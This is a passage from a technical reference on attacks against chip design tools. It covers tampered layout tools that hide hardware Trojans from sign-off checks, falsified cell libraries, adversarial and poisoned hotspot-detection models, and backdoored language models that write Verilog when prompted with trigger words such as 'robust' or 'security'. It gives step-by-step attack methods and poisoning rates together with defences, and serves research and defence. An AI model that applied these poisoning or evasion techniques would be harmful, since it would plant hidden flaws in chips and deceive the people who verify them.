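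Earlier researchers had reported a synthesis Trojan that passed equivalence checking. Basu and colleagues reply that its RTL relied on "don't care" values, which let the synthesis tool choose the output. Commercial teams avoid such RTL because simulation handles it badly and style-checking software flags it. The other way to pass the check is to corrupt the equivalence checker too, which is harder if it comes from a different vendor.

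### Two netlists that nobody compares

The placement and routing attack is the most instructive in *CAD-Base* because every sign-off check can work correctly and still miss it. When routing finishes, the software writes several files from its internal database, including two netlists. One is for timing analysis and the equivalence check. The other is for layout-versus-schematic (LVS) comparison, the sign-off check that confirms that the layout contains the intended circuit. Design teams want two because the LVS netlist includes power connections and filler cells, which the other checks don't need.

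Suppose a corrupted tool is laying out the 32-bit adder from the start of this reference. The RTL and the netlist from synthesis are both clean.

1. The tool works out what the circuit does, using the same kind of analysis as an equivalence checker, and adds a Trojan to its database. To recognise one particular pair of 32-bit numbers, the trigger has to test 64 bits. That takes 21 four-input gates plus some inverters. One more gate corrupts the sum.
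2. The tool places and wires these gates like any others and writes the layout file for the factory, with the Trojan in it.
3. It writes the LVS netlist, also with the Trojan in it.
4. It writes the netlist for the other checks without the Trojan. It also leaves the Trojan out of a second description of the layout, in a format called DEF, from which the timing software estimates wire delays.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
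|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | Clean RTL with clean netlist | Match for all 2⁶⁴ inputs |
| Timing analysis | Clean netlist with the required clock speed | Pass |
| Design rules | Shapes in the altered layout with the foundry's rules | Pass, since the Trojan's gates are ordinary cells |
| LVS | Altered layout with altered netlist | Match |
| Not run | Clean netlist with altered netlist | Would show the extra gates |

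The design team now has a full set of passing reports and sends the altered layout to the foundry. Basu and colleagues rated this attack high but reported no experiment with it. Their experiments at this stage covered milder faults. In one, they added artificial obstacles that forced wires to run close together, and every design they tried then had more pairs of wires likely to disturb each other. In the other, they removed 38 pairs of power connections from an ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor, and parts of it received too little voltage. They rated those faults medium because the likely result is a somewhat larger share of faulty chips, a loss the company could bear.

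As a defence, they proposed recovering a netlist from the layout file and checking it against the clean one. They wrote that this was impossible at the time because no software could convert a layout into a netlist.

The claim that no program recovered a netlist from a layout was wrong, or at least much too broad. LVS software has to derive a netlist from the layout before comparing it. The free layout program KLayout has done this since version 0.26, according to its *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview*, and it can save the result to a file for use in a simulator, according to its *LVS Input/Output*. Two other free programs divide the work, with Magic extracting the netlist and Netgen comparing it, according to UNIC-CASS's *Layout-Versus-Schematic using Netgen*. Magic dates from the 1980s, and the flow diagram in *CAD-Base* itself lists Netgen at the sign-off stage. The researchers may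 have meant that no program recovered a netlist in gate-level Verilog, which equivalence checkers normally read, since LVS tools typically produce a list of transistors and connections. A team can get around that difference in format.

One way is to change what the LVS software compares. It uses whatever reference netlist the user supplies, as KLayout's *LVS Compare* makes clear, so a team could supply the netlist that has already passed the equivalence check. The team would first have to add the power connections and filler cells to it, preferably with a script that doesn't come from the maker of the layout tool.

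A simpler way is to run the equivalence check a second time, between the RTL and the LVS netlist. If the RTL matches the LVS netlist, and the LVS netlist matches the layout, then the layout matches the RTL. In the adder example, the second run would fail and report the triggering pair of numbers. Chip companies already have the software for both methods, so the high rating depends on a gap that is easy to close. It is unclear how many companies have this gap. Both methods also assume that the LVS software has not been tampered with, because a corrupted extractor could leave out the extra gates.

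Open-source tools for FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture, show the same weakness on a smaller scale. In *Analysis of Attack Surfaces and Practical Attack Examples* (2021), Sunkavilli, Zhang and Yu edited the files that one program in a design flow writes for the next. The VTR toolchain stopped when they altered one file so that it no longer matched an earlier one, but carried on when they altered both consistently. It also could not detect changes to the circuit's logic. In one test, the researchers changed an 8-bit random number circuit so that it produced only a few of its usual 255 values. In another, using the Symbiflow toolchain, they added a circuit to an AES design that leaked the encryption key, and ran it on an FPGA board.

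### Timing, testing and false cell libraries

Basu and colleagues couldn't alter Synopsys's timing tool, PrimeTime, so they gave it a cell library with false delays for two kinds of gate. They cut one gate's listed rise time, a measure of how long its output takes to switch on, from 0.82 to 0.12. The software that generates test patterns uses PrimeTime's timing figures to choose where to test for slightly slow connections, so with the false figures, more defective chips would have passed the factory test. The researchers rated the attack medium because it doesn't cause the defects itself.

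A more harmful version would approve a circuit for tape-out even though it is too slow for its clock. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) describe in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* how a corrupted software library inside a timing tool might do this, but they call the scenario speculative and didn't build the attack. A chip that fell far short of its clock speed would probably fail bench testing, but only after the company had paid for the masks.

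Tampering with the last two tools in *CAD-Base* can only help hide existing flaws. When the first chips come back from the foundry, engineers record a few internal signals and reconstruct others from them. Basu and colleagues swapped two of the 32 signals that the software had chosen, which reduced the engineers' ability to reconstruct the rest by at most 3.8%. They also made a test-pattern generator skip some faults, which lowered its coverage by at most 1.17%. An attacker at the foundry would benefit from knowing which spots the tests skip, but this requires accomplices at two different companies.

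The cell library is a better target than *CAD-Base* suggested. A library also describes what each cell does, and vendors often deliver it in a binary form that engineers can't read. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) falsified an open-source 45-nanometre library by labelling a small AND gate as an OR gate and listing it as smaller than the real OR gates. The synthesis software was set to minimise area, so it used the false cell in place of 439 real OR gates in the arithmetic unit of or1200, an open-source processor. The design's calculated area fell by about 3%, but the factory would have made AND gates in those places.

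In a second test they falsified cells in the part of the processor that passes data between registers, without changing total area or power. Cadence's Conformal, a leading equivalence checker, passed the tampered design. The checker looks up what each cell does, and if it uses the falsified library, it finds an OR gate where the RTL specifies one. Simulating the netlist with the separate Verilog descriptions of the cells exposed the mismatch. *CAD-Base*'s low rating for logic synthesis therefore holds only if the equivalence checker gets its cell descriptions from a source the attacker hasn't touched.

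Saravanan and colleagues built their own tool, also called SynFuzz, to look for such mismatches. It feeds the same random inputs to the RTL and the netlist, compares the results, and repeats the test with other libraries and synthesis tools. It found seven new synthesis bugs in three processors and an encryption circuit. In 12 hours, though, it exercised only 67% to 70% of the cell behaviour in the larger processors, and a rare trigger could easily lie in the rest.

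Two papers from July 2026 are about Trojans hidden inside library cells. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a library whose cells contain deactivated Trojans, so the design company sees nothing wrong. The foundry later replaces them with active versions. This needs a dishonest foundry, but foundries often supply the library too, so one organisation could carry out both steps. To show that the attack could work, the researchers converted two existing libraries, Saed32nm and Sky130nm. They also trained machine learning models to tell infected designs from clean ones.

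In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), Saravanan, Paria and colleagues automated the creation of cells that hide Trojans, for circuits of different sizes. Most Trojan detectors examine the RTL or the netlist. A netlist only names each cell, so a detector reading it can't see what the vendor has put inside. The researchers want design teams to validate the cells themselves.

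### Malicious files and honest tools

An attacker can corrupt a design tool without working for the software vendor. Design programs read large, complicated files from outside suppliers, and a bug in the code that reads them may let an attacker take over the program with a malicious file.

In *HeisenTrojans*, Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues (2023) looked for such bugs in six open-source tools: the synthesis tools Yosys and ABC, the simulators Icarus Verilog and Verilator, the waveform viewer GTKWave, and Z3, a logic solver that verification tools use. They tested each with a fuzzer, a program that makes thousands of small changes to an input file and checks for crashes. They found 37 distinct bugs and judged 12 of them exploitable.

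All 37 were memory errors. Some made the tool follow an empty address and crash, which is rarely more than a nuisance. Others made it write outside the block of memory set aside for the data, and an attacker who controls what it writes there can sometimes make the tool run their own code. The researchers did this with one synthesis tool, using a specially written Verilog file to make it print a harmless message. They withheld the tool's name while its maintainers worked on a fix. They went no further, and note that taking over the whole computer would also require a flaw in its operating system.

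The paper reports that 83% of the tools, or five of the six, had exploitable bugs. Its breakdown by tool supports only four of six, or 67%, because it lists only crash bugs for Z3 and ABC and marks them as not exploitable. The reported number of bugs is probably too low, since 24 hours of fuzzing exercised only 5% to 23% of each tool's code. The researchers didn't test commercial tools, because fuzzing a program without its source code is slow and unreliable, but they suspect that those tools have the same kinds of bug.

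This attack targets the licensee's computer, so checks on the circuit do not protect against it. The malicious file describes legitimate hardware and would produce a sound chip. An attacker could hide the file in a licensed circuit block, in the test inputs delivered with it or in a script, and a vendor's encryption would keep the customer from reading it. Once inside the computer, the attacker could steal designs or replace the design tools with corrupted ones. The attacker can therefore be an outsider, a case that *CAD-Base* left out. A circuit block can also endanger the company that installs it even if the block has no access to secrets on the finished chip.

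A malicious file can also make an untampered tool build the wrong circuit without taking it over. *Lost in Translation* (Solt and Razavi, 2025) describes a fuzzer that searches for translation bugs, in which a tool misreads valid RTL. The fuzzer generates random circuits, runs them through several simulators and compares the results. It found 31 new bugs in four popular open-source tools, including 20 translation vulnerabilities. The work led to 25 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

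Solt's summary of *Lost in Translation* explains how an attacker could exploit a translation bug in a design tool. The attacker writes a piece of RTL that should always output 0 under the rules of the language, but that the tool wrongly turns into a constant 1, and connects a backdoor to that signal. The backdoor looks permanently off to anyone reading the code and to software that analyses it, but it is on in the circuit the tool builds. *Lost in Translation* demonstrates the method with a backdoor to protected kernel data, hidden in the researchers' own copy of CVA6, an open-source processor core. The method combines well with an ordinary rare trigger, which hides the backdoor from simulation while the mistranslation hides it from code analysis.

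An equivalence checker will report a mismatch between the RTL and the netlist if it reads the odd piece of RTL correctly, but it will pass the design if it shares the synthesis tool's mistake. So far there is less evidence of such mistakes in commercial synthesis tools. When Saravanan and colleagues tested Synopsys's and Cadence's tools on ten known Yosys translation bugs, both produced correct netlists every time.

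A backdoored language model that writes RTL could also, in principle, learn to produce constructs that a widely used tool misinterprets. A reviewer would see code that appears to do nothing.

### Borrowed code inside the tools

Design tools depend on software libraries that other people maintain, for jobs such as reading scripts and unpacking compressed files. In October 2026, Hashmat and colleagues reported that third parties wrote 62% of the shared libraries that Yosys loads when it runs and more than 90% of the functions compiled into it. Some of the libraries the tools rely on had not been updated in over a decade. The paper's title alludes to Sunburst, the malware that intruders inserted into updates of SolarWinds' network software in 2020.

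The researchers then wrote a program that combined known kinds of software supply chain attack with known kinds of attack on chip design. It produced 717 possible routes from compromised software to a damaged design. They rated the feasibility of 60 as high, 346 as moderate and 311 as low. A high rating means that their survey of the tools found weaknesses of the relevant kind, not that anyone has carried out the attack. Hardware Trojans were the largest group, with 216 routes, but none of these got a high rating. The 60 highly feasible routes all involve disrupting the tools or tampering with the design in other ways.

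Researchers built three attacks against Yosys. In the first, a malicious version of the library that unpacks compressed design files copied the design to another file as Yosys read it. In the second, a library gave Yosys a fake or empty file in place of the real RTL, so synthesis failed. In the third, a library inserted an invalid line into the RTL as Yosys read it, which produced a broken netlist and made the later stages fail.

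The first is the most worrying of the three because it has no visible effect, but it would still have to get the copy out of the company. None of the tools examined opened a network connection or needed administrator rights, so a company could run them on computers with no route to the internet. The other two would take up some of a team's time but would not put a flaw in a chip, since a design that fails synthesis never reaches tape-out.

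A library that can insert an invalid line could also insert a valid one that acts as a Trojan. Yosys would then synthesise the altered RTL faithfully. An equivalence checker that opened the original file would find the difference, unless it read the file through the same library.

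## Poisoned models that judge chip layouts

A design tool can also mislead engineers when nobody has tampered with its code. A predictive model learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker can change its answers by changing those examples or the layout it examines. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on models that detect lithographic hotspots, the parts of a layout that are likely to print badly.

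### How a neural network finds hotspots

Many of the shapes that a foundry prints are much smaller than the wavelength of the light it uses, so the light spreads as it passes through the mask and neighbouring shapes interfere with each other. Two wires may run together, or a via, the small metal plug that connects one layer of wiring to the next, may print at a fraction of its intended size. Mask makers distort the shapes to compensate and add assist features, thin bars near a via that help it print correctly but don't print themselves. Some patterns, called hotspots, still fail when the process varies slightly, even though they can obey all of the foundry's design rules.

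Simulating the light finds hotspots accurately but takes too long to repeat on a whole chip after every change. Comparing the layout with a library of known hotspots is quick but misses new kinds. A neural network can in principle learn what hotspots have in common and flag ones it has never seen. *Enhancing Layout Hotspot Detection Efficiency with YOLOv8 and PCA-Guided Augmentation* (2024) points out that foundries have plenty of training data, because they process large quantities of layouts and know where the hotspots are.

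To make the training data, software cuts layouts into small squares called clips, one or two micrometres across, and simulates how each will print. It labels a clip a "hotspot" if the simulation shows a serious error. It then turns each clip into a black-and-white image and compresses it into several thousand numbers. A convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the clip is a hotspot. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its answers closer to the labels.

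### Altering the layout

*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a vendor that sells a circuit block as finished layout and wants to hide poor work from the customer's hotspot detector. Moving the vias might break the circuit, so the vendor instead adds a few assist features of ordinary size, at legal distances from other shapes.

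The researchers trained two detectors, with 9 and 15 layers, and wrote a program that added up to 20 bars to a clip, one at a time, choosing each to lower the detector's hotspot probability. When the program had access to the detector's internal weights, it fooled the smaller network on 99.7% of the hotspots they tried and the larger one on 85.5%. When it could only submit clips and read the probabilities, it took much longer but fooled the smaller network on 99.7% and the larger one on 93.3%. On average, the new bars covered no more than 0.5% of the clip.

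Assist features are meant to improve printing, so some of the new bars might have repaired the hotspots. The researchers simulated the altered clips and found that 77% to 87% of those that fooled a detector were still hotspots. Counting only those, the attacks succeeded on about 66% to 86% of the clips attempted.

The detectors also classified only about 72% of clips correctly to begin with. The researchers also attacked a detector with more than 90% accuracy on a public benchmark, and concluded that accuracy alone doesn't make a detector hard to fool. They lacked the data to check by simulation whether the clips altered in this second attack were still hotspots.

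An attacker limited to one or two changes does less well. *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that can remove assist features as well as add them. Changing at most one per clip cut the share of hotspots the detector caught from 83.9% to 61.8%, and changing up to three cut it to 45.8%.

Retraining weakens the attack but does not stop it. Liu, Yang and colleagues generated altered clips from their own training data, used simulation to confirm which were still hotspots, and added those to the training set with the correct label. After two rounds, a vendor attacking the smaller network could hide 37.2% of the hotspots it tried to hide, down from 99.7%. The network's accuracy on normal clips stayed the same.

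### Poisoning the training data

The same group at New York University studied an attacker inside the chip company. *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, a 2020 conference paper by Liu, Tan and colleagues, describes a malicious physical designer, someone who turns netlists into layouts. The designer's team is replacing slow simulation with a hotspot detector trained on its own designers' layouts. The insider can't control the training or choose the network, and can't break design rules, change what the circuit does or deliberately create hotspots. The insider wants the detector to miss existing hotspots, so that more of the finished chips are faulty.

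1. The insider picks a small metal shape to serve as the input cue. It is a copy of a shape that already appears in the team's layouts, so it looks ordinary.
2. The insider adds the shape to clips that print well, always in the same position and at least 65 nanometres from other metal, so that it touches nothing. A simulation of each altered clip shows whether it still prints well, and the insider discards any that don't.
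3. The team trains its detector on a collection that includes these clips, all with the label "non-hotspot".
4. When a later layout contains a hotspot, the insider adds the same shape to it, and the detector clears it.

The poisoned layout clips are labelled correctly, so anyone who simulates one again will get the same label. In an earlier attack on image recognition, by contrast, researchers put stickers on stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs, which a person checking the data could spot.

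The researchers added 7,586 poisoned clips to 177,218 clean ones, an increase of about 4.3%. This percentage understates the effect because every poisoned clip was a non-hotspot. About one in ten of the non-hotspots in the training set had the shape in that position, and the researchers added it to none of the hotspots. The shape was therefore a reliable sign of a good clip, and probably an easier one to learn than the fine geometry that determines how a pattern prints.

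A detector trained only on clean data classified 95% of hotspots and 82% of non-hotspots correctly. The poisoned detector misclassified 97% of the hotspots that contained the cue (the attack success rate). The study reports that accuracy on clean clips held up but gives no figure. In a later experiment with a similar attack, the same group found that clean accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, so testing the detector on ordinary clips would give a team no reason to suspect an attack.

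The 97% applies only to hotspots with room for the shape. The researchers tried to add it to all 145,489 hotspots in their test set, and it fitted legally into 13,888 of them. The attack would therefore have hidden about 9% of all the hotspots. An insider might hide more hotspots by using several shapes, but the researchers tried only one.

The study also tested only one amount of poison, the maximum that would fit. One designer in a large team would contribute a smaller share, but that might still be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a single poisoned example is very likely to create a backdoor. The proof covers simpler models than a convolutional hotspot detector, but it is a good reason not to assume that anything below 4% is safe.

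| | Altered layout | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A vendor of finished blocks | A designer whose layouts train the model |
| What the attacker must know | The model's weights, or its answers to many test clips | Nothing about the model |
| Effort for each hotspot | A new search for the right bars | Adding the same shape again |
| State of the model | Sound | Backdoored |
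| Best published defence | Retraining on altered clips | Adding simulated variants of every training clip |

### Diluting the poison

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Busters*, first considered three existing defences designed for image recognition. None suited chip layouts.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the cue by searching for a small change that pushes inputs towards the suspect answer. When the researchers ran it on a poisoned detector, it produced a pattern that looked nothing like the real shape. Neural Cleanse doesn't account for the rules of chip layouts, which can gain only whole metal shapes at legal distances from their neighbours, whereas an ordinary photograph can change anywhere and by any amount.

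Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be there. It needs a set of examples known to be clean, and a company that doesn't know which of its designers is dishonest has no such set. NNoculation retrains the network on clean examples with random noise added. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after noise is added, but noise in a layout can break the design rules or turn a good pattern into a hotspot.

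The researchers' own defence relies on that sensitivity. For every training clip, hotspot or not, a program makes variants by moving the edges of some shapes by a few nanometres, and simulation gives each legal variant its true label. A few variants of good clips turn out to be hotspots. If the original contained the cue, the new hotspot usually does too, so the cue now appears in both kinds of clip in the training data and stops being a reliable sign of either. The team doesn't need to know what the cue is or who planted it.

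The researchers tested this on two networks, one with 9 layers and one with 13. They poisoned about a tenth of the training clips, more than in the earlier study.

| Variants made from each clip | Attack success rate, smaller network | Attack success rate, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% |
| 50 | 8% | 4% |
| 500 | 3% | 1% |

With 500 variants per clip, the larger network also became more accurate on clean clips, recognising 95% of hotspots and 92% of non-hotspots, up from 91% and 81%. Each variant took about 0.9 seconds to prepare on one processor thread, so preparing 500 for each of the 22,194 training clips would take about 115 days on a single thread, or a little over a day on a hundred. A company would need to do this once for each training set.

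These figures rest on only 106 test hotspots with the cue, and each comes from a single training run. The researchers also didn't test the defence against an insider who knew about it. Such a person could add the cue only to clips that print well by a wide margin, because variants of those clips would seldom become hotspots. Even without this planning, the poisoned clips yielded new hotspots about a third as often as the clean ones.

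These studies used small networks that examine one clip of a fixed size. Newer detectors, such as the 2024 design based on the YOLOv8 image model, find several hotspots in one larger image. The published results don't show whether a single shape would fool these newer detectors as easily.

### Who can reach the model

An attacker can use an altered layout to fool a model only if they control what the model receives. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Dark Side* that outsiders rarely have this control in chip design. Hotspot detectors are an exception because design teams receive finished blocks from other companies. A model that predicts routability, meaning how easily the wires will fit, takes its inputs from the design team's own software. An attacker who could edit those inputs could probably edit the netlist too, and would gain more from that than from making a prediction wrong.

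Xie and colleagues nevertheless attacked a routability model. Small changes to the image that shows where the clock wiring runs made the forecast almost meaningless. But the changes were visible to the naked eye, and the researchers applied them to the image rather than to a real placement. *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* (2024) describes a more realistic attack on models that forecast where too many wires will need the same space. The attack moves cells slightly but keeps each one within its own square of the grid that the routing software uses to plan the wires. The placement stays valid and the planned routes don't change, so any change in the forecast is an error.

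*The Dark Side* covers three other concerns, including the theft of training designs. Even with the model's weights and a close estimate of its output for a secret design, the researchers recovered only a rough picture of it, which showed all six of the design's large blocks and three that didn't exist. They rated this attack impractical.

Copying a model was much easier. The researchers sent unlabelled layouts to a congestion model and trained their own model on its predictions. The copy scored 0.796, where 0.5 is random guessing, which was close to the original's score. A second copy, also trained on a small amount of labelled data, scored higher than the original. Xie and colleagues suggest that vendors return only a yes or no instead of a probability. This would also block the version of the 2019 hotspot attack that uses the detector's probabilities, although an attacker could still practise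 the attack on a copy of the detector.

The last concern is that a model can be unreliable even without an attacker. One congestion model scored 0.83 on average but below 0.70 on a few designs. Engineers have trouble noticing such a drop because measuring it requires the slow calculations the model was meant to replace. A backdoor could go unnoticed for the same reason.

Synopsys's tight control of its training data is a defense against poisoning, and Mike Borza gave it as a reason for confidence. He told Semiconductor Engineering that the data come from designs that have reached tape-out or silicon, and that the company vets what it adds.

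This is a good defence against an outsider slipping files into the vendor's collection, but it does nothing against an altered layout, which fools a model even if its training data are clean. It also doesn't protect models that customers train themselves. According to Xie and colleagues, some commercial tools already let customers build delay or congestion models from their own designs, and some chip companies develop models entirely in-house. The insider in the poisoning study works at such a company. If several companies train a model together without sharing their designs, as some researchers propose, one dishonest member could poison it for all of them.

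Vetting might fail even at a vendor. A reviewer who simulates the poisoned hotspot clips will find that every label is true, and a design that contains the cue can still reach tape-out. Borza also expects verification to expose a Trojan in the vendor's design data because the Trojan adds behaviour that the specification doesn't define, but the cue in a hotspot clip is an isolated piece of metal that adds no behaviour.

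### What a missed hotspot costs

If a team simulates the whole layout at sign-off, it will find the hotspots that the model missed. The team then has to move wires late in the project and repeat its timing and layout checks, which takes time but doesn't damage the chip. A bad congestion forecast also wastes time without damaging the chip, because the error will show up when the routing software tries to draw the wires, perhaps after hours or days of work.

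The danger is greater if the team simulates only the clips that the model flags. Suppose a layout has 100,000 clips and 5% of them are hotspots, roughly the proportion in the clean data for *Bias Busters*. A detector as accurate as the clean one in the poisoning study would catch 4,750 of the 5,000 hotspots, miss 250 and raise 17,100 false alarms. The team would then simulate about 22,000 clips instead of 100,000. Now suppose the detector has a backdoor and an insider has added the cue to the 10% of hotspots with room for it. The detector would miss 485 of those 500 and, at its usual error rate, 225 of the rest. That makes 710 missed hotspots, almost three times as many as before.

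Even without a backdoor, a detector that misses 250 hotspots is a poor final check, so a careful team would want full simulation anyway. A precaution that takes less computation is to simulate a random sample of the clips that the detector has cleared. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about nine hotspots on average if the detector had the backdoor and about three if it didn't. Two-thirds of the hotspots that the backdoored detector missed would have the same shape in the same place, which might help the engineers find the cue.

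Any hotspots that reach the foundry will lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Factory tests should catch most of the faulty chips, but a weak connection could pass and fail later in a customer's machine. This kind of sabotage costs the company money without giving the attacker access to anything on the chip. A backdoor in a model that searches for hardware Trojans would be more serious, since no conventional sign-off check would find a Trojan already in the RTL.

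## Backdoors in language models that write circuit code

A poisoned hotspot detector lowers a company's yield, but a poisoned language model that writes RTL can change what the chip does. Developers usually make such a model by fine-tuning, which continues a general model's training on a smaller collection of written requests, each paired with RTL that answers it. Good examples are scarce because chip companies keep their RTL secret, so developers use files from public repositories or have another model write examples, often without checking either for security flaws.

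### RTL-Breaker

*RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) presents the first backdoor attack on models that write RTL code. The attacker can add examples to the training data, for instance through a GitHub repository they own, but can't interfere with the training process.

A common word would be a poor cue because it would set off the backdoor by accident and might expose it. An invented word would stand out in the data, and no engineer would type it. The researchers counted the words in the training collection of VeriGen, an earlier Verilog model, and found that "secure" and "robust" were rare. An engineer might well use either word when asking for an important circuit.

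They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Between 4% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. For a memory block, there were four or five poisoned examples and 95 clean ones. GPT-3.5 reworded the requests and wrote varied versions of both the clean and the malicious code, which helped the model learn that the cue separated the two.

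The researchers tried cues in five places.

| Where the cue sits | Cue | Circuit | What the backdoored model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | "arithmetic" | 4-bit adder | A correct but slower adder |
| A comment in the training code, with the same words in the request | "simple" and "secure" | Priority encoder, which picks the most urgent of several signals | A wrong output for one input pattern |
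| The module's name | "robust" | Arbiter, which shares out access to a resource | Access for one fixed user whenever a certain set of users asks |
| A signal's name | "writefifo" | FIFO, a queue that releases data in order of arrival | A queue that fails to store one particular value |
| The code's structure | "negedge", the Verilog keyword for a falling clock edge | Memory | A fixed wrong value from one address |

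The last four payloads are small hardware Trojans with triggers that are easy to hit. The queue drops one of the 256 possible 8-bit values, so a simulation that sends it 1,000 random values has a 98% chance of including that value. Mankali and colleagues accept that ordinary verification would catch payloads like these and that a serious attacker would need a rarer trigger. They didn't include one because they considered reusing a published Trojan trivial.

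The adder is a subtler case because it has no trigger and never gives a wrong answer. In response to a request for a 4-bit adder, the model wrote a carry look-ahead adder. In response to a request for a "4-bit arithmetic adder", it wrote a ripple-carry adder, the simple chain described at the start of this reference. Let gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ, which is 1 when position i produces a carry itself, and pᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ, which is 1 when it passes on a carry from the right. In these symbols, the carry formula given earlier becomes

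cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

The look-ahead adder substitutes each carry into the next, so that every carry depends only on the inputs. The carry into the last of the four positions is

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

If every gate takes one unit of time, the last bit of the sum arrives after six units in the ripple-carry adder and four in the look-ahead adder. At 32 bits, the times would be 62 and about 12 units.

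Both designs should add correctly, so neither simulation nor an equivalence check would detect the slow one. Timing analysis would flag it only if it were too slow for the target clock speed, and synthesis software might replace it with a faster structure. The attack would at most make the chip slightly worse.

The clean look-ahead adder printed in the paper also has an error. The line that computes the sum combines each bit with the carry meant for the bit to its right, so the adder gives 4 for 1 + 1. A simulation would reject the clean code and accept the malicious code. Small Verilog models make many such mistakes, which makes an attack somewhat harder to notice.

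Mankali and colleagues tested the backdoored models on the VerilogEval coding exercises to see whether an ordinary benchmark would expose the backdoors. The model with the module-name cue scored 97% as high as the clean model, and the model with the signal-name cue scored 95% as high. These differences are too small to raise suspicion. The benchmark could hardly have exposed the backdoors, since it doesn't test the rare words that serve as cues.

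Deleting all comments from the training code would remove one place to hide a backdoor's cue, but the researchers found that it cut the model's pass rate to about 62% of what it had been. A model probably learns much of the connection between English and Verilog from comments. Deleting them would also leave cues in names, requests and code structure untouched.

The paper describes the malicious output as appearing "systematically and reliably" but gives no attack success rate.

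### How many examples an attacker needs

While testing a defence in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often backdoored models produce their payload. They fine-tuned three open code models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, on about 12,000 examples, of which 5% were poisoned. With the word "security" as the cue, in the style of RTL-Breaker, the models produced the payload on 82% to 98% of requests that contained it. Two cruder cues, the meaningless token "cf" inserted three times and the sentence "Make sure the code is correct.", worked about as well.

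The payload in these experiments was always the same two lines, which make a second copy of the module's input and include an instruction to the synthesis software not to delete it. Yang and colleagues describe the payload as a covert register that captures the input, which could later leak through a side channel, but the printed lines don't create a register. In Verilog, the keyword "reg" declares a variable, and whether the variable becomes a storage element depends on the code that assigns it. This code has no clock and updates the variable whenever the input changes, so it describes combinational logic, which stores nothing. The payload also has no trigger and connects to no output. The extra wire might slightly change the chip's power consumption, but the researchers didn't measure any leak.

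The high success rates are therefore good evidence that a model will follow a cue, but not that it could write a harmful Trojan that survives verification. A fixed payload is also easier for the model to learn than a real Trojan adapted to each circuit, and a text search would find the fixed payload in seconds.

When the researchers poisoned only 1% of the collection, or about 120 examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the payload on 46% of the requests with a cue. When they poisoned 10%, it did so on 97%.

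An attacker could also poison the general model before anyone fine-tunes it. That model learns from a much larger collection, but the attacker may not need many more files. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the cue, but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a cue, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

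Other evidence suggests, to the contrary, that the share of poisoned examples matters. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that makes a model respond more favorably to Catholicism whenever a request mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack worked just as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean training examples as with twice as many of each. Nobody has run this comparison for Verilog. Either way, one person with a few GitHub accounts could upload a few hundred files.

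### Screening the training data

Developers could try to remove poisoned examples before training. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) screens both the requests and the RTL in the training data. It scores the wording of each request for suspicious terms, rewrites the request several ways and keeps the version with the lowest score. It also turns the RTL into a graph of how data moves between signals, and uses a neural network trained on Trojans to reject graphs that resemble them.

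The researchers fine-tuned two models with and without the screen, then sent them 125 requests that contained cues. They also tested a separate defence, in which ChatGPT 5.1 rewords each request before the model sees it.

| Defence | Attack success rate, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Attack success rate, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Screening the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording the requests | 37% | 40% |
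| Both | 33% | 37% |

For the Qwen model, screening changed the outcome of about five requests, which could be chance. The test also favoured the screen, because all the Trojans came from 70 originals in five kinds of circuit, which ChatGPT had expanded into 2,500 variants. The neural network had therefore trained on Trojans very similar to those it had to find. The researchers don't report how many it missed, but even a small share may be enough for an attack to work. If an attacker plants 1,000 examples and a screen catches 90% of them, the remaining 100 are close to the number with which Yang and colleagues achieved a 46% success rate.

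A deeper limitation of screening is that it evaluates examples separately from the data they will join. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction. This copy answered in German on 72% of requests that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training on the Michael lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of them led to German in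 at most 4% of answers.

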